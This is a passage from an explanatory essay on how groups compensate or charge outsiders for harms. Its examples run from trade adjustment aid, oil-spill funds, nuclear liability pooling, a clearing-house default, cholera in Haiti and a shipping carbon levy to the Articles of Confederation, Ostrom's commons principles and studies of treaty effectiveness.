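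### When the programme exists but the money doesn't arrive

The United States has a scheme with the same purpose as the miners' aid, but funded it from general taxation instead of a levy. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs because of imports. A group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the government, which decided whether imports had contributed enough to the job losses. If they had, the workers could receive retraining, income support while they trained, and help with moving. The original test was so strict that no petition succeeded before 1969, and Congress relaxed it in 1974.

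The rise of Chinese manufacturing put the scheme under far more strain than any single tariff cut. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the losses in *The China Syndrome* (2013) by comparing 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some specialised in furniture or toys, which China exported in growing quantities, and others in goods that it hardly sold abroad. To avoid mistaking a fall in American demand for the effect of imports, they also used the growth of Chinese sales to other rich countries, which American demand would not explain.

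For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker that an area faced over a decade, the share of its working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and annual wage income fell by about $550 per working-age adult. Competition from China accounted for about a quarter of the country's decline in manufacturing employment over the period.

Total government payments rose by about $58 for each resident of such an area. The two figures cover different groups, since residents include children and pensioners, but payments clearly replaced only a small part of the lost wages. Trade Adjustment Assistance made up about 23 cents of the $58, while disability benefits rose more than thirty times as much. American consumers gained from cheaper goods, and the country may well have come out ahead, but the programme designed to move money from those who gained to those who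 lost moved almost none.

The figure is low partly because many workers never filed petitions. A shop assistant whose customers had all worked at the closed factory also had no claim. Those who did get help seem to have benefited. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient officials with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Workers who got assistance had earned about $50,000 more after ten years, though their advantage faded over time. This suggests that the programme's main weakness was how few people it reached.

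The programme now reaches hardly anyone new. The law that authorised it began phasing it out on 1 July 2022, after which the Department of Labor could no longer approve petitions. Workers approved earlier kept their benefits. Congress had not revived the programme by the end of 2025, even though the United States had by then raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, which also creates gains and losses.

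### The penalty for reporting an outbreak

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government that discovers a dangerous new virus must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that the outbreak may be an international emergency. Everyone else gains from the warning, but the country that gives it may lose visitors and export orders. Unlike miners and factory workers, who lose from decisions that others have made, the government can sometimes avoid this loss by saying nothing.

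On 25 November 2021, South Africa announced that scientists in southern Africa had identified the Covid-19 variant that the WHO named Omicron. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the next day, and the United States soon barred most foreign travellers from eight countries in the region. Dutch officials then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the announcement. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Britain and the United States lifted them within about five weeks, when Omicron was already spreading in both countries. The bans may have delayed the variant's spread slightly, but tourist businesses in southern Africa bore the cost at the start of their summer, and nobody compensated them.

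Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting a virus would save a country $100 million in illness and the rest of the world $10 billion, but cost the country $500 million in trade and tourism. On these numbers alone, the country would do better to keep quiet, unless it expected someone else to detect the virus soon. A payment of a little over $400 million would make reporting worthwhile, and would cost the other countries about 4 per cent of what they gained. South Africa reported without any payment, so money is not the only motive, and scientists who share data openly can make concealment impossible. A government with weaker laboratories and a larger tourist industry might still hesitate.

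The existing rules offer little protection. Under the Regulations, countries that restrict travel beyond the WHO's advice have to explain their reasons, and the WHO can ask them to reconsider, but it can't fine them or make them pay. The World Bank once had an insurance scheme for epidemics, launched in 2017. It paid out according to the number of deaths and how far a disease had spread, so a country that stopped an outbreak early received nothing. During the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, the insurance did not pay because too few people had died in a second country.

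Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, countries would share pathogens and genetic data through a common system. In return, manufacturers that join the system would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Governments left the detailed rules to an annex, which they were still negotiating in early 2026 and were due to put to the WHO's assembly that May. The agreement cannot open for signature until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect.

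This could greatly help poorer countries, many of which shared data in 2021 and then waited months for vaccines. But the agreement distributes supplies according to risk and need, so a country that raised the alarm would have no better claim than an equally needy one that kept quiet. The annex covers pathogens and the benefits from using them, not losses from cancelled flights and orders. If another variant appeared in Botswana, its hotels would still depend on other governments not restricting travel.

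## Can a group be made to pay for the damage it does to outsiders?

Botswana's hotels have no claim against the governments whose travel bans empty them. But in more than 120 countries, a fisherman whose shore is covered in oil from a wrecked tanker can claim against the ship's owner, and then against a fund that oil importers pay for. He had no say in whether the oil went by sea, so he is as much an outsider to the trade as the weavers were to the dye treaty.

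### Tanker owners and oil importers

Governments negotiated this arrangement after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled its cargo off Cornwall in 1967, and they revised it in 1992. The money comes in layers, and the treaties set the limits in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.36 in late 2025.

1. The shipowner pays first. He is liable even if neither the ship nor its crew was at fault, as IOPC Funds (2017), the organisation that runs the compensation funds, explains. There are a few exceptions, such as acts of war. In return he can normally limit what he pays to 4.51 million SDR for a small ship, plus 631 SDR for every ton above 5,000, up to 89.77 million SDR. An insurer has to guarantee the money.
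2. If that is not enough, the 1992 Fund pays the rest, until the two layers together reach 203 million SDR. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil a year by sea, and each pays in proportion to its tonnage.
3. Some countries also belong to a Supplementary Fund, which importers there finance in a similar way. It raises the total for one spill to 750 million SDR, according to IOPC Funds (2018).

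Suppose a 50,000-ton tanker causes 300 million SDR of damage. The owner's insurer pays about 33 million and the 1992 Fund pays 170 million. The Supplementary Fund pays the remaining 97 million if the affected country belongs to it. If not, every claimant gets about 68 per cent of their loss. REMPEC's undated *IOPC Funds* lists only 31 of the 1992 Fund's 114 members as also belonging to the Supplementary Fund.

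The funds had dealt with nearly 160 spills by 2025 and paid about $1 billion (IOPC Funds, 2025). That is a small sum for such a large industry, partly because serious spills have become rare. ITOPF, which advises tanker owners on spills, counted about 79 spills a year of more than seven tonnes in the 1970s and about six a year in the 2010s. Double hulls and port inspections probably explain more of that fall than liability does.

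The damage from the *Prestige* spill far exceeded the compensation available under the system. The tanker broke in two off north-west Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Under the lower limits then in force, the owner's insurer and the 1992 Fund together had to pay no more than €171.5 million. The Fund could not pay everyone in full, so it began by paying 15 per cent of each loss it had accepted. Spanish courts eventually put the damage at more than €1.4 billion, over eight times the limit. Part of that figure was for harm to nature itself, which the Fund does not cover beyond the reasonable cost of restoration. The Spanish government compensated many of the victims, which left taxpayers with much of the loss. The Spanish courts also held the insurer liable for up to $1 billion, and Spain was still trying to collect in the English courts more than twenty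 years after the wreck.

Governments created the Supplementary Fund the year after the *Prestige* sank, but even its higher limit would not have covered the whole Spanish award.

The funds compensate the victims of an ordinary spill well, but they do less to make anyone careful. If importers in the member countries receive 1.5 billion tonnes of oil in a year, the 170 million SDR in the example costs them about 15 cents a tonne, while crude oil costs hundreds of dollars a tonne. A refinery that hires well-kept tankers pays the same 15 cents as one that hires the cheapest it can find. Economists call this problem moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when other people will bear most of the loss. Shipowners have more reason to be careful, because insurers will charge them more or refuse to cover them if their ships are bad. Since 2006 shipowners have also voluntarily refunded part of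 what the two funds pay out, which moves some of the cost back to them.

But the worst owners may have no real insurance. In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and leaked oil onto the coast. Nobody could find an insurer, so the 1992 Fund had to pay compensation. Spills from the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil from Russia and Iran, often with doubtful insurance, could cost the Fund much more. Refineries that had nothing to do with the sanctioned oil would then be paying for the damage.

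### Reactors and the neighbours who watch them

American nuclear power companies face a bigger shared bill than oil importers do. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they owe the public after an accident, and the owners of all the large reactors pool most of the liability up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors, says in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the cap helped to attract private investment. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner in the pool pays a retrospective premium, which is charged only after an accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge for legal costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme and gives a yearly maximum of $24.7 million for each, so an owner could take more than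 six years to pay in full. The insurance and the premiums together come to a little over $16 billion.

After an accident that did $5 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million. Each reactor would then owe

($5 billion − $500 million) ÷ 95 ≈ $47 million

The owner of the reactor that failed would owe $47 million for it, about 1 per cent of the damage and the same amount as for every other reactor. Liability alone would give the owner little reason to spend money on safety, but the owner would also lose a reactor worth billions. The other owners would lose $47 million per reactor through no fault of their own, so they have a reason to care how well other companies run their plants.

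American nuclear power companies inspect one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, spend about two weeks at a site, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reads them out at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant did badly has to face the people whose companies would share the cost of an accident there. INPO can also take its concerns past the executives to a company's board. Regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty, and INPO then told the board that the company's management was failing. The chairman and the president soon left.

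The shared premium gives operators a good reason to keep up their inspections, but it doesn't seem to have been enough to start them. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, four years before INPO existed, at only $5 million per reactor. The companies started inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island made them fear that another accident would close the whole industry, which is roughly how the political scientist Joseph Rees explains it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Insurers had paid the claims from Three Mile Island without collecting the premium from other owners. Congress raised the premium to $63 million in 1988, when INPO was already well established.

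INPO had other advantages. Most power companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they could show another company's engineers round a plant without losing customers to that company. The mutual company that insures the plants considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs a power company money as well as embarrassing it. In 1980, American reactors each shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s most went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. The government tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement.

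Congress would have to approve any compensation for losses above $16 billion, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Taxpayers could pay, the industry could be charged again, or the people who lived near the plant could go without. No American accident has come close to the limit, but Japan's government estimated in December 2023 that compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident would reach ¥9.2 trillion, or about $64 billion, four times the American pool. The cap is therefore a subsidy, and its value depends on how likely such an accident is. The Congressional Budget Office judged in 2008 that it was worth less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. That may be right, but there is little data on accidents of that size.

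### Whose money a clearing house spends

Clearing houses show what happens when a pool of this kind has to pay. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial trade, so that if the buyer goes bankrupt the seller still gets his money. It collects a deposit called margin from each trader and keeps a default fund to which its members contribute. When a trader fails, the clearing house uses up his deposit first, then some of its own capital, and then the fund, which is mostly the money of members who did nothing wrong. It normally publishes this order in advance.

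The deposit a clearing house holds from a member, called margin, is usually enough to cover the losses if that member fails. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a London clearing house had to unwind interest-rate contracts with a face value of $9 trillion, and it needed only about a third of Lehman's margin. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) compares this with a much smaller failure that went badly.

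Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded on his own account, had bet that electricity prices in Germany and the Nordic countries would move closer together. On 10 September 2018 the gap between them widened by 17 times the average change in earlier sessions, according to FIA, a trade association for the futures industry. Aas could not pay the extra margin demanded by Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm, which declared him in default the next morning. It invited four of the market's 166 members to bid for his contracts. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral.

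| Source of money, in the order used | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's own collateral | not published | all of it |
| Nasdaq's capital for this market | €7 million | €7 million |
| Fund paid for by the other members | €166 million | €107 million |
| Further Nasdaq capital, then a general fund | not needed | nothing |

Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that the members had until the following Monday to refill the fund or face default themselves. They met the deadline. The pool worked as protection for everybody else. The people on the other side of Aas's trades got what he owed them, and the failure did not spread.

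The arrangement did a poor job of making people careful. Nasdaq decided how much margin Aas had to provide. It gave him a 50 per cent discount because it assumed that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together, and BIS found that it required no extra margin even though his position made up a large part of a shrinking market. Nasdaq bore the first €7 million of any loss and none of the next €166 million, so it had good reason to avoid a small default but much less reason to worry about a large one. Low margins also attract business to a clearing house. BIS mentions competition as a possible reason for lax margins in general, but it couldn't say why Nasdaq had set these margins so low.

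The members had the same reason as reactor owners to watch one another, but they could not see what Aas was doing, and Nasdaq did not show traders its stress tests. Nasdaq had increased the fund from €74 million to €133 million in June and to €166 million on 1 September, and Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reports that these two demands for money were the only warnings members got. If the fund had stayed at €74 million, it would have run out. One member gave notice that it was leaving, according to *BIS slams Nasdaq Clearing for risk management failures*. In 2021 the Swedish financial regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor. Nasdaq therefore paid for its mistake only because a regulator made it, and the fine went to the Swedish state rather than to the members who had lost €107 million.

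### Cholera in Haiti

No regulator can fine the United Nations. In October 2010, nine months after an earthquake wrecked Haiti's capital, 454 soldiers from Nepal joined the UN's peacekeeping mission there. Nepal had just had a cholera outbreak, and the UN did not test the soldiers for the disease. Their camp, which contained its sewage badly, stood above a stream that runs into the Artibonite, Haiti's largest river. Within days people downstream were dying of cholera, which nobody had recorded in Haiti for at least a century. By 2019 the official count was about 820,000 cases and nearly 10,000 deaths, both probably underestimates.

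The UN at first denied responsibility. An expert panel it appointed reported in 2011 that sewage had contaminated the river with a South Asian strain, but declined to blame anyone in particular. Genetic studies then matched the strain closely to samples from Nepal, and in 2013 the panel's members wrote that the peacekeepers had most likely brought it.

Joseph Lewnard and other epidemiologists estimated in 2016 that a course of antibiotics before departure would have cost less than a dollar per soldier and might have cut the risk of introducing cholera by as much as 91 per cent. Almost any chance of having to pay for an epidemic would have justified spending that amount, which comes to under $500 for the whole contingent.

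But there was no such prospect. A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from suit in national courts but obliges it to provide another way of settling private claims. The agreement that let the mission into Haiti called for a claims commission, which the UN never set up. When lawyers submitted claims for about 5,000 victims in 2011, the UN took over a year to reply that they were "not receivable" because they would involve a review of political and policy matters. The victims sued in New York, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2015 because of the UN's immunity, and an appeal failed in 2016.

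A serious argument for immunity is that a mission any local court could bankrupt would not last long, and countries might stop sending troops. The lawyers had asked for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness, which would have come to more than $40 billion over the whole epidemic. But the General Assembly had already limited the UN's liability in 1998, when it capped compensation for injury, illness or death at $50,000 a person in ordinary claims against peacekeeping missions. At that rate the deaths alone would have cost about $500 million. Members were then paying nearly $8 billion a year in compulsory peacekeeping dues, so they could have found the money over a few years, much as reactor owners would.

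In December 2016 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for not having done enough about the outbreak, but did not accept legal responsibility. He promised $400 million over two years, half to fight cholera and half to help those who had suffered most. He had to ask governments for donations because they would not let him add the cost to their dues. In 2020 some of the UN's own human rights experts complained that the fund had raised about 5 per cent of the $400 million and spent $3.2 million. That spending comes to roughly $320 for each person who died. The help for victims went mainly into community projects, not to the families.

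The sanctions appeals had the same result, even though this time the UN itself had caused the damage. Payment still depended on the goodwill of governments that felt no loss if they refused.

### A right to complain

The World Bank gives outsiders more opportunity to complain. In the 1980s it lent money for a dam on the Narmada river in India that would displace well over 100,000 people. After protests, an independent review found in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own resettlement rules, and the next year the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel. Any two people who believe that a Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can ask the Panel's three members to investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. The Panel reports to the board, not to the managers who made the loan. The managers then propose what to do, and the board decides.

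The Panel can't order anyone to pay, and it can't stop a project, but a complaint can still be very effective. In 2000 the Panel criticised a plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers into a part of Qinghai, in western China, where Tibetans and Mongols lived. The Bank's board wanted changes that China would not accept, so China withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the project itself. The Bank was no longer contributing to any harm, but the people who had feared the settlers were no safer, and they had lost the only body that would hear their complaint.

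When the Bank does agree to put something right, the borrowing government often has to carry out the remedy, and sometimes pays for it with borrowed money. The manager who approved a bad project may face an embarrassing report, which is more than Haiti's victims could impose on anyone, but the embarrassment bears no relation to what the villagers lost.

Fishermen in Gujarat tried the courts instead, suing the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for lending to companies, over a coal-fired power station it had helped to finance. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that such organisations do not have absolute immunity under American law. The fishermen still lost, because lower courts found that the conduct they complained of had taken place mainly in India. The Supreme Court's ruling would not have helped the Haitians either, since the UN's immunity comes from its own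 treaty.

### A charge on ships' emissions

Ships produce nearly 3 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. These gases do their damage slowly and all over the world, whereas cholera outbreaks and oil spills happen at an identifiable time and place. No islander can trace his flooded house to a particular voyage, so a fund like the one for oil spills would be of little use. Governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, have instead been discussing a charge on the emissions themselves, which is close to Pigou's tax.

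In April 2025 nations approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework, which would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 tons. It sets two targets for the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, and both get stricter every year. According to *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025), the easier target in 2028 would be 4 per cent below the usual level and the harder one 17 per cent below. Shipowners would pay $380 for every tonne of emissions above the easier target and $100 for every tonne between the two. The owner of a ship that beat the harder target would earn credits to sell to owners whose ships had missed the easier one.

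For a ship that went on burning ordinary fuel in 2028, the average charge on each tonne of emissions would be

4% × $380 + 13% × $100 = $15.20 + $13.00 = $28.20

The other 83 per cent of its emissions would cost nothing. Pacific island states had asked for a levy of at least $150 on every tonne, the European Union had proposed $100, and the shipowners' association had suggested $20. The average is therefore near the bottom of that range. The incentive to cut emissions is stronger than the average suggests, because the first tonnes a ship cuts save it $380 each. The targets also tighten, so by 2035 the same ship would pay about $127 a tonne on average if prices stayed the same.

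Gabbatiss reports that researchers at University College London expected the charge to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first. The money would go into a fund run under the IMO, not to national treasuries. The IMO says the fund's uses include training, help for vulnerable countries, and rewards for ships that use very clean fuel. The researchers thought the rewards alone might cost $12 billion to $24 billion a year by the early 2030s, which might leave little for anything else. The help for vulnerable countries is mostly meant to offset the effects of the new rules, such as more expensive food imports, so an islander who loses his house to the sea would probably get nothing. The framework would therefore charge shipowners for part of the harm they do but compensate hardly any of the people harmed.

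Governments approved the draft in April by 63 votes to 16. The United States had walked out of the talks, and Pacific states were among those that abstained because they wanted it to go further. To become law, the draft then needed the support of two-thirds of the voting parties to the relevant treaty. The April vote, with 80 per cent in favour, would have met that threshold.

In October 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) put off a vote on its Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Before the meeting, two members of the American cabinet warned that countries supporting the charge could face tariffs, sanctions, port fees and limits on visas for their crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. They also threatened individual officials with sanctions. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn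 for a year, which needed only a simple majority, and won by 57 votes to 49, as WorldPorts' *Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026* (2025) reported. The United States had used the threat of trade penalties, which Nordhaus proposed as a way to bring states into a climate agreement, to keep states out of one. It is hard to know how many governments changed sides because of the threats, since some already had doubts about the cost.

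The second attempt failed in December 2026. Most countries still backed the two targets and the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but they did not adopt the rules. Instead, they approved an outline for further talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two later, and it does not set the numbers. It also adds an option based on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Owners who missed the target could invest in projects to clean up shipping, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. An owner who picks a profitable project might then be no worse off for having missed the target, which would largely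 defeat the purpose of a charge.

Talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting that October. According to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), no charge can now begin before 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. Tuvalu, whose highest ground is a few metres above the sea, has a vote at the IMO but very little to bargain with. Its minister Simon Kofe said after the December meeting that the country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice. The Court advised in July 2025 that a state which breaches its climate obligations may owe reparation to the states it injures. That opinion is not binding, and the Court can decide a case only against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction.

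## What separates the institutions that manage it from those that do not?

In the 1780s, the United States Congress was about as weak as the International Court of Justice is today. It could ask the thirteen states for money but could not make them pay. The same states then gave a new federal government the power to tax, so their history allows an unusually close comparison of two sets of rules.

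### Thirteen states before and after

Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, Congress paid for the army and the national debt through requisitions. It decided how much it needed and gave each state a quota. Besharov (2002), reviewing the political scientist Keith Dougherty's book *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation*, explains that each state had to raise its share but could choose how. By Dougherty's count, the states supplied about half of the soldiers Congress asked for and about 40 per cent of the money.

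With thirteen equal states, each dollar a state sent to Congress bought that state about eight cents' worth of defence. Dougherty (2009), in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who complained that everyone used "the probable delinquency of other States" as an excuse for not paying.

Poverty explains some of the shortfall, since the war had been ruinously expensive. But *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty, 2000) found that when the war ended, the states became more able to raise money and less willing to hand it over. In Shays' Rebellion of 1786, indebted farmers in Massachusetts rose against taxes and the courts that were seizing their land. Congress asked the states to pay for troops and received almost nothing, although *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) shows that the states had enough money to fund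 an army. Massachusetts put down the rebellion itself, with money that rich Bostonians lent because their own property was at risk.

It is perhaps more surprising that the states paid as much as they did, and Dougherty (2001) examines why in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*. His test of troop requisitions, *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2016), suggests, with one caveat, that states contributed when the army was protecting their own interests. NATO's smaller members similarly spent more on troops that also guarded their own borders.

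Congress knew what was wrong and tried to get its own income. In February 1781 it asked the states to let it collect a duty on imports. Amending the Articles required the approval of all thirteen states, Rhode Island refused, and the request had failed by December 1782, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). Congress asked again in 1783, but New York would not agree on terms Congress could accept.

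New York had a good reason to refuse. Much of what people in New Jersey and Connecticut bought from abroad came through its port, so its import duty made them pay for its government. Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787* recounts that when Congress requisitioned $3 million in 1785, the legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore it. Neither state had a large port, and both were already taxing their farmers heavily to pay off their own debts. The next year, according to the Tax Foundation, Congress considered charging states 10 per cent a year on late payments, but this would not have helped much because Congress could not have collected the late fees either.

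The Constitution removed the state legislatures from the collection of federal revenue. From 1789 federal officers collected duties from merchants at the ports, and federal courts could hear cases against anyone who didn't pay. In 1792 the government took in about $3.7 million, more than nine-tenths of it from customs. The Constitution also took effect once nine states had ratified it, so Rhode Island could no longer block everyone else. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, which ratified the Constitution eleven days later by 34 votes to 32.

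In 1790 the federal government also agreed to take over $21.5 million of the states' war debts. The states had just given up their import duties, and this relieved them of much of the spending those duties had covered. But Virginia had already paid off a large part of its debt, and Virginians objected to being taxed for states that had not. Hamilton won enough votes partly by agreeing to put the new capital on the Potomac, next to Virginia. Commissioners then worked out each state's contribution to the war and reported in 1793 that seven states had given about $3.5 million more than their share and that the other six owed the same amount. The seven received federal bonds, but the six paid hardly any of what they owed, so federal taxpayers covered most of the difference.

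Other things changed at about the same time. The country was recovering from a slump, and war in Europe from 1793 brought American ships a great deal of business. Alexander Hamilton was an exceptionally able treasury secretary, and George Washington's prestige made the new government easier to obey. These explain some of the later rise in revenue, but they do not explain why requisitions had failed in both war and peace. New York's customs house had been collecting import duties throughout the 1780s, so there was money to collect. The new government's power to tax very probably made most of the difference.

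*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* argues that the difficulty of raising money from the states was a benefit of the old system. The argument has some merit, because a government that has to ask for money finds it harder to waste. But soldiers and bondholders had already provided the service and loans that the states had promised to pay for, so they bore the cost when the states held back money.

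The Constitution dealt with the costs that states imposed on one another, but it made it easier for states to impose costs together on people who had no say. The new revenue also paid for an army that defeated the Native nations of the Ohio country in 1794, and those nations then gave up most of what is now Ohio. The Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, which increased the southern states' share, though enslaved people could not vote.

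### Eight principles from pastures and canals

Elinor Ostrom looked for similar patterns in much smaller institutions. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that have shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, some for centuries, with others that ruined what they shared. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to enforce the rule.

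Ostrom did not find any single set of rules that all the successful communities used. She found eight features that most of them shared:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who receive more also contribute more.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors, who are users themselves or answer to the users, watch both the resource and the people using it.
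5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Members have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government lets them make their own rules.
8. Large systems are built up from smaller ones.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), the most thorough check of Ostrom's design principles, examined 91 studies and concluded that the evidence supported the principles well. It also split three of the principles in two, as Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* notes. For example, it separated suiting local conditions from matching contributions to benefits, since a community might manage one without the other.

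*Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016), by Jacopo Baggio and colleagues, went further by examining combinations of principles in 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Some principles mattered more in some settings than in others. Clear membership was important for fish, which move, and monitoring was important for forests and canals, which stay in place. Both halves of the second principle (rules that suit the place and contributions in proportion to benefits) were important in all three settings.

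This is good evidence, though it has limits. The original studies measured success in different ways, and a village whose people already trust one another may find it easier both to look after its forest and to hold meetings about it. The communities are also small, and most have a government above them, which states do not. The principles mainly describe how a group protects itself from its own members, so an irrigation community could satisfy nearly all of them while leaving the next village downstream without water.

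### Do treaties change anything?

For states, the broadest evidence is less encouraging. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They kept 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. To compare effects as different as trade flows and child deaths, they converted each into a standard score that shows how far it differs from what chance would produce.

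In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Two of the largest benefits for people's rights came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

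The researchers also compared four kinds of provision in treaties outside trade and finance: complaints procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was associated with better results. Treaties from large forums also tended to do worse than those from small ones, perhaps because negotiators had to weaken the text until everybody could accept it. This is consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's account of decision costs, in which agreement becomes harder as more people have to consent.

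Poirier and Hoffman go too far in concluding that future treaties outside trade are unlikely to be worth the effort if they have no enforcement. The studies covered only 53 of more than 250,000 existing treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, citing an interview with Poirier. Torture and overfishing are also harder to measure than trade, so a useful treaty on either might show no clear effect. Some of the results are hard to trust, too. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to have the most harmful effects and was associated with more child labour, but nearly every country joined it within a few years, which leaves researchers with very few countries to compare them with.

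The timing of the effects is also odd. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that studies found much smaller effects from ratification than from signing, and none from a treaty coming into force. Hoffman, who describes the results in the article, thinks negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. But it is at least as likely that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

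Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater reached a similar view of environmental treaties without the statistics. After negotiations on plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025, they wrote in *Nature* that such treaties suffer from "institutional paralysis", in which many meetings and decisions have little effect, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

### The trouble with counting kept promises

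Governments usually keep their treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that enforcement hardly mattered. They thought most breaches came from vague wording or from governments too poor or disorganised to comply, and that advice and money worked better than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may only show that states promised little. In their analogy, a school board member cuts orchestra rehearsals, then counts the wrong notes at concerts. She hears no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties too, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises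 that they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it makes states change what they would otherwise have done. By that standard, many arms treaties were shallow. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have let them increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, so both countries could have obeyed it without much effort.

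They also worked out how much punishment a deeper treaty needs. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent holds when each country expects to lose the treaty's benefits for two periods if it cheats. The largest cut that any threat can support is about 37 per cent, which requires a threat to end cooperation for ever. These figures depend on the assumptions, but they show why a mild penalty that sustains a modest treaty would be too weak for an ambitious one.

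World trade has followed roughly this pattern. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling took effect unless every member opposed it. This worked until December 2019, when the appeals body could no longer hear cases because the United States had refused to approve new judges. A losing country could then avoid a final ruling by appealing.

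Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol as shallow because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before states had ratified it. That is fair for the original agreement among rich countries, which had strong reasons of their own to act, but less fair once governments had replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out and paid China and India to take part.

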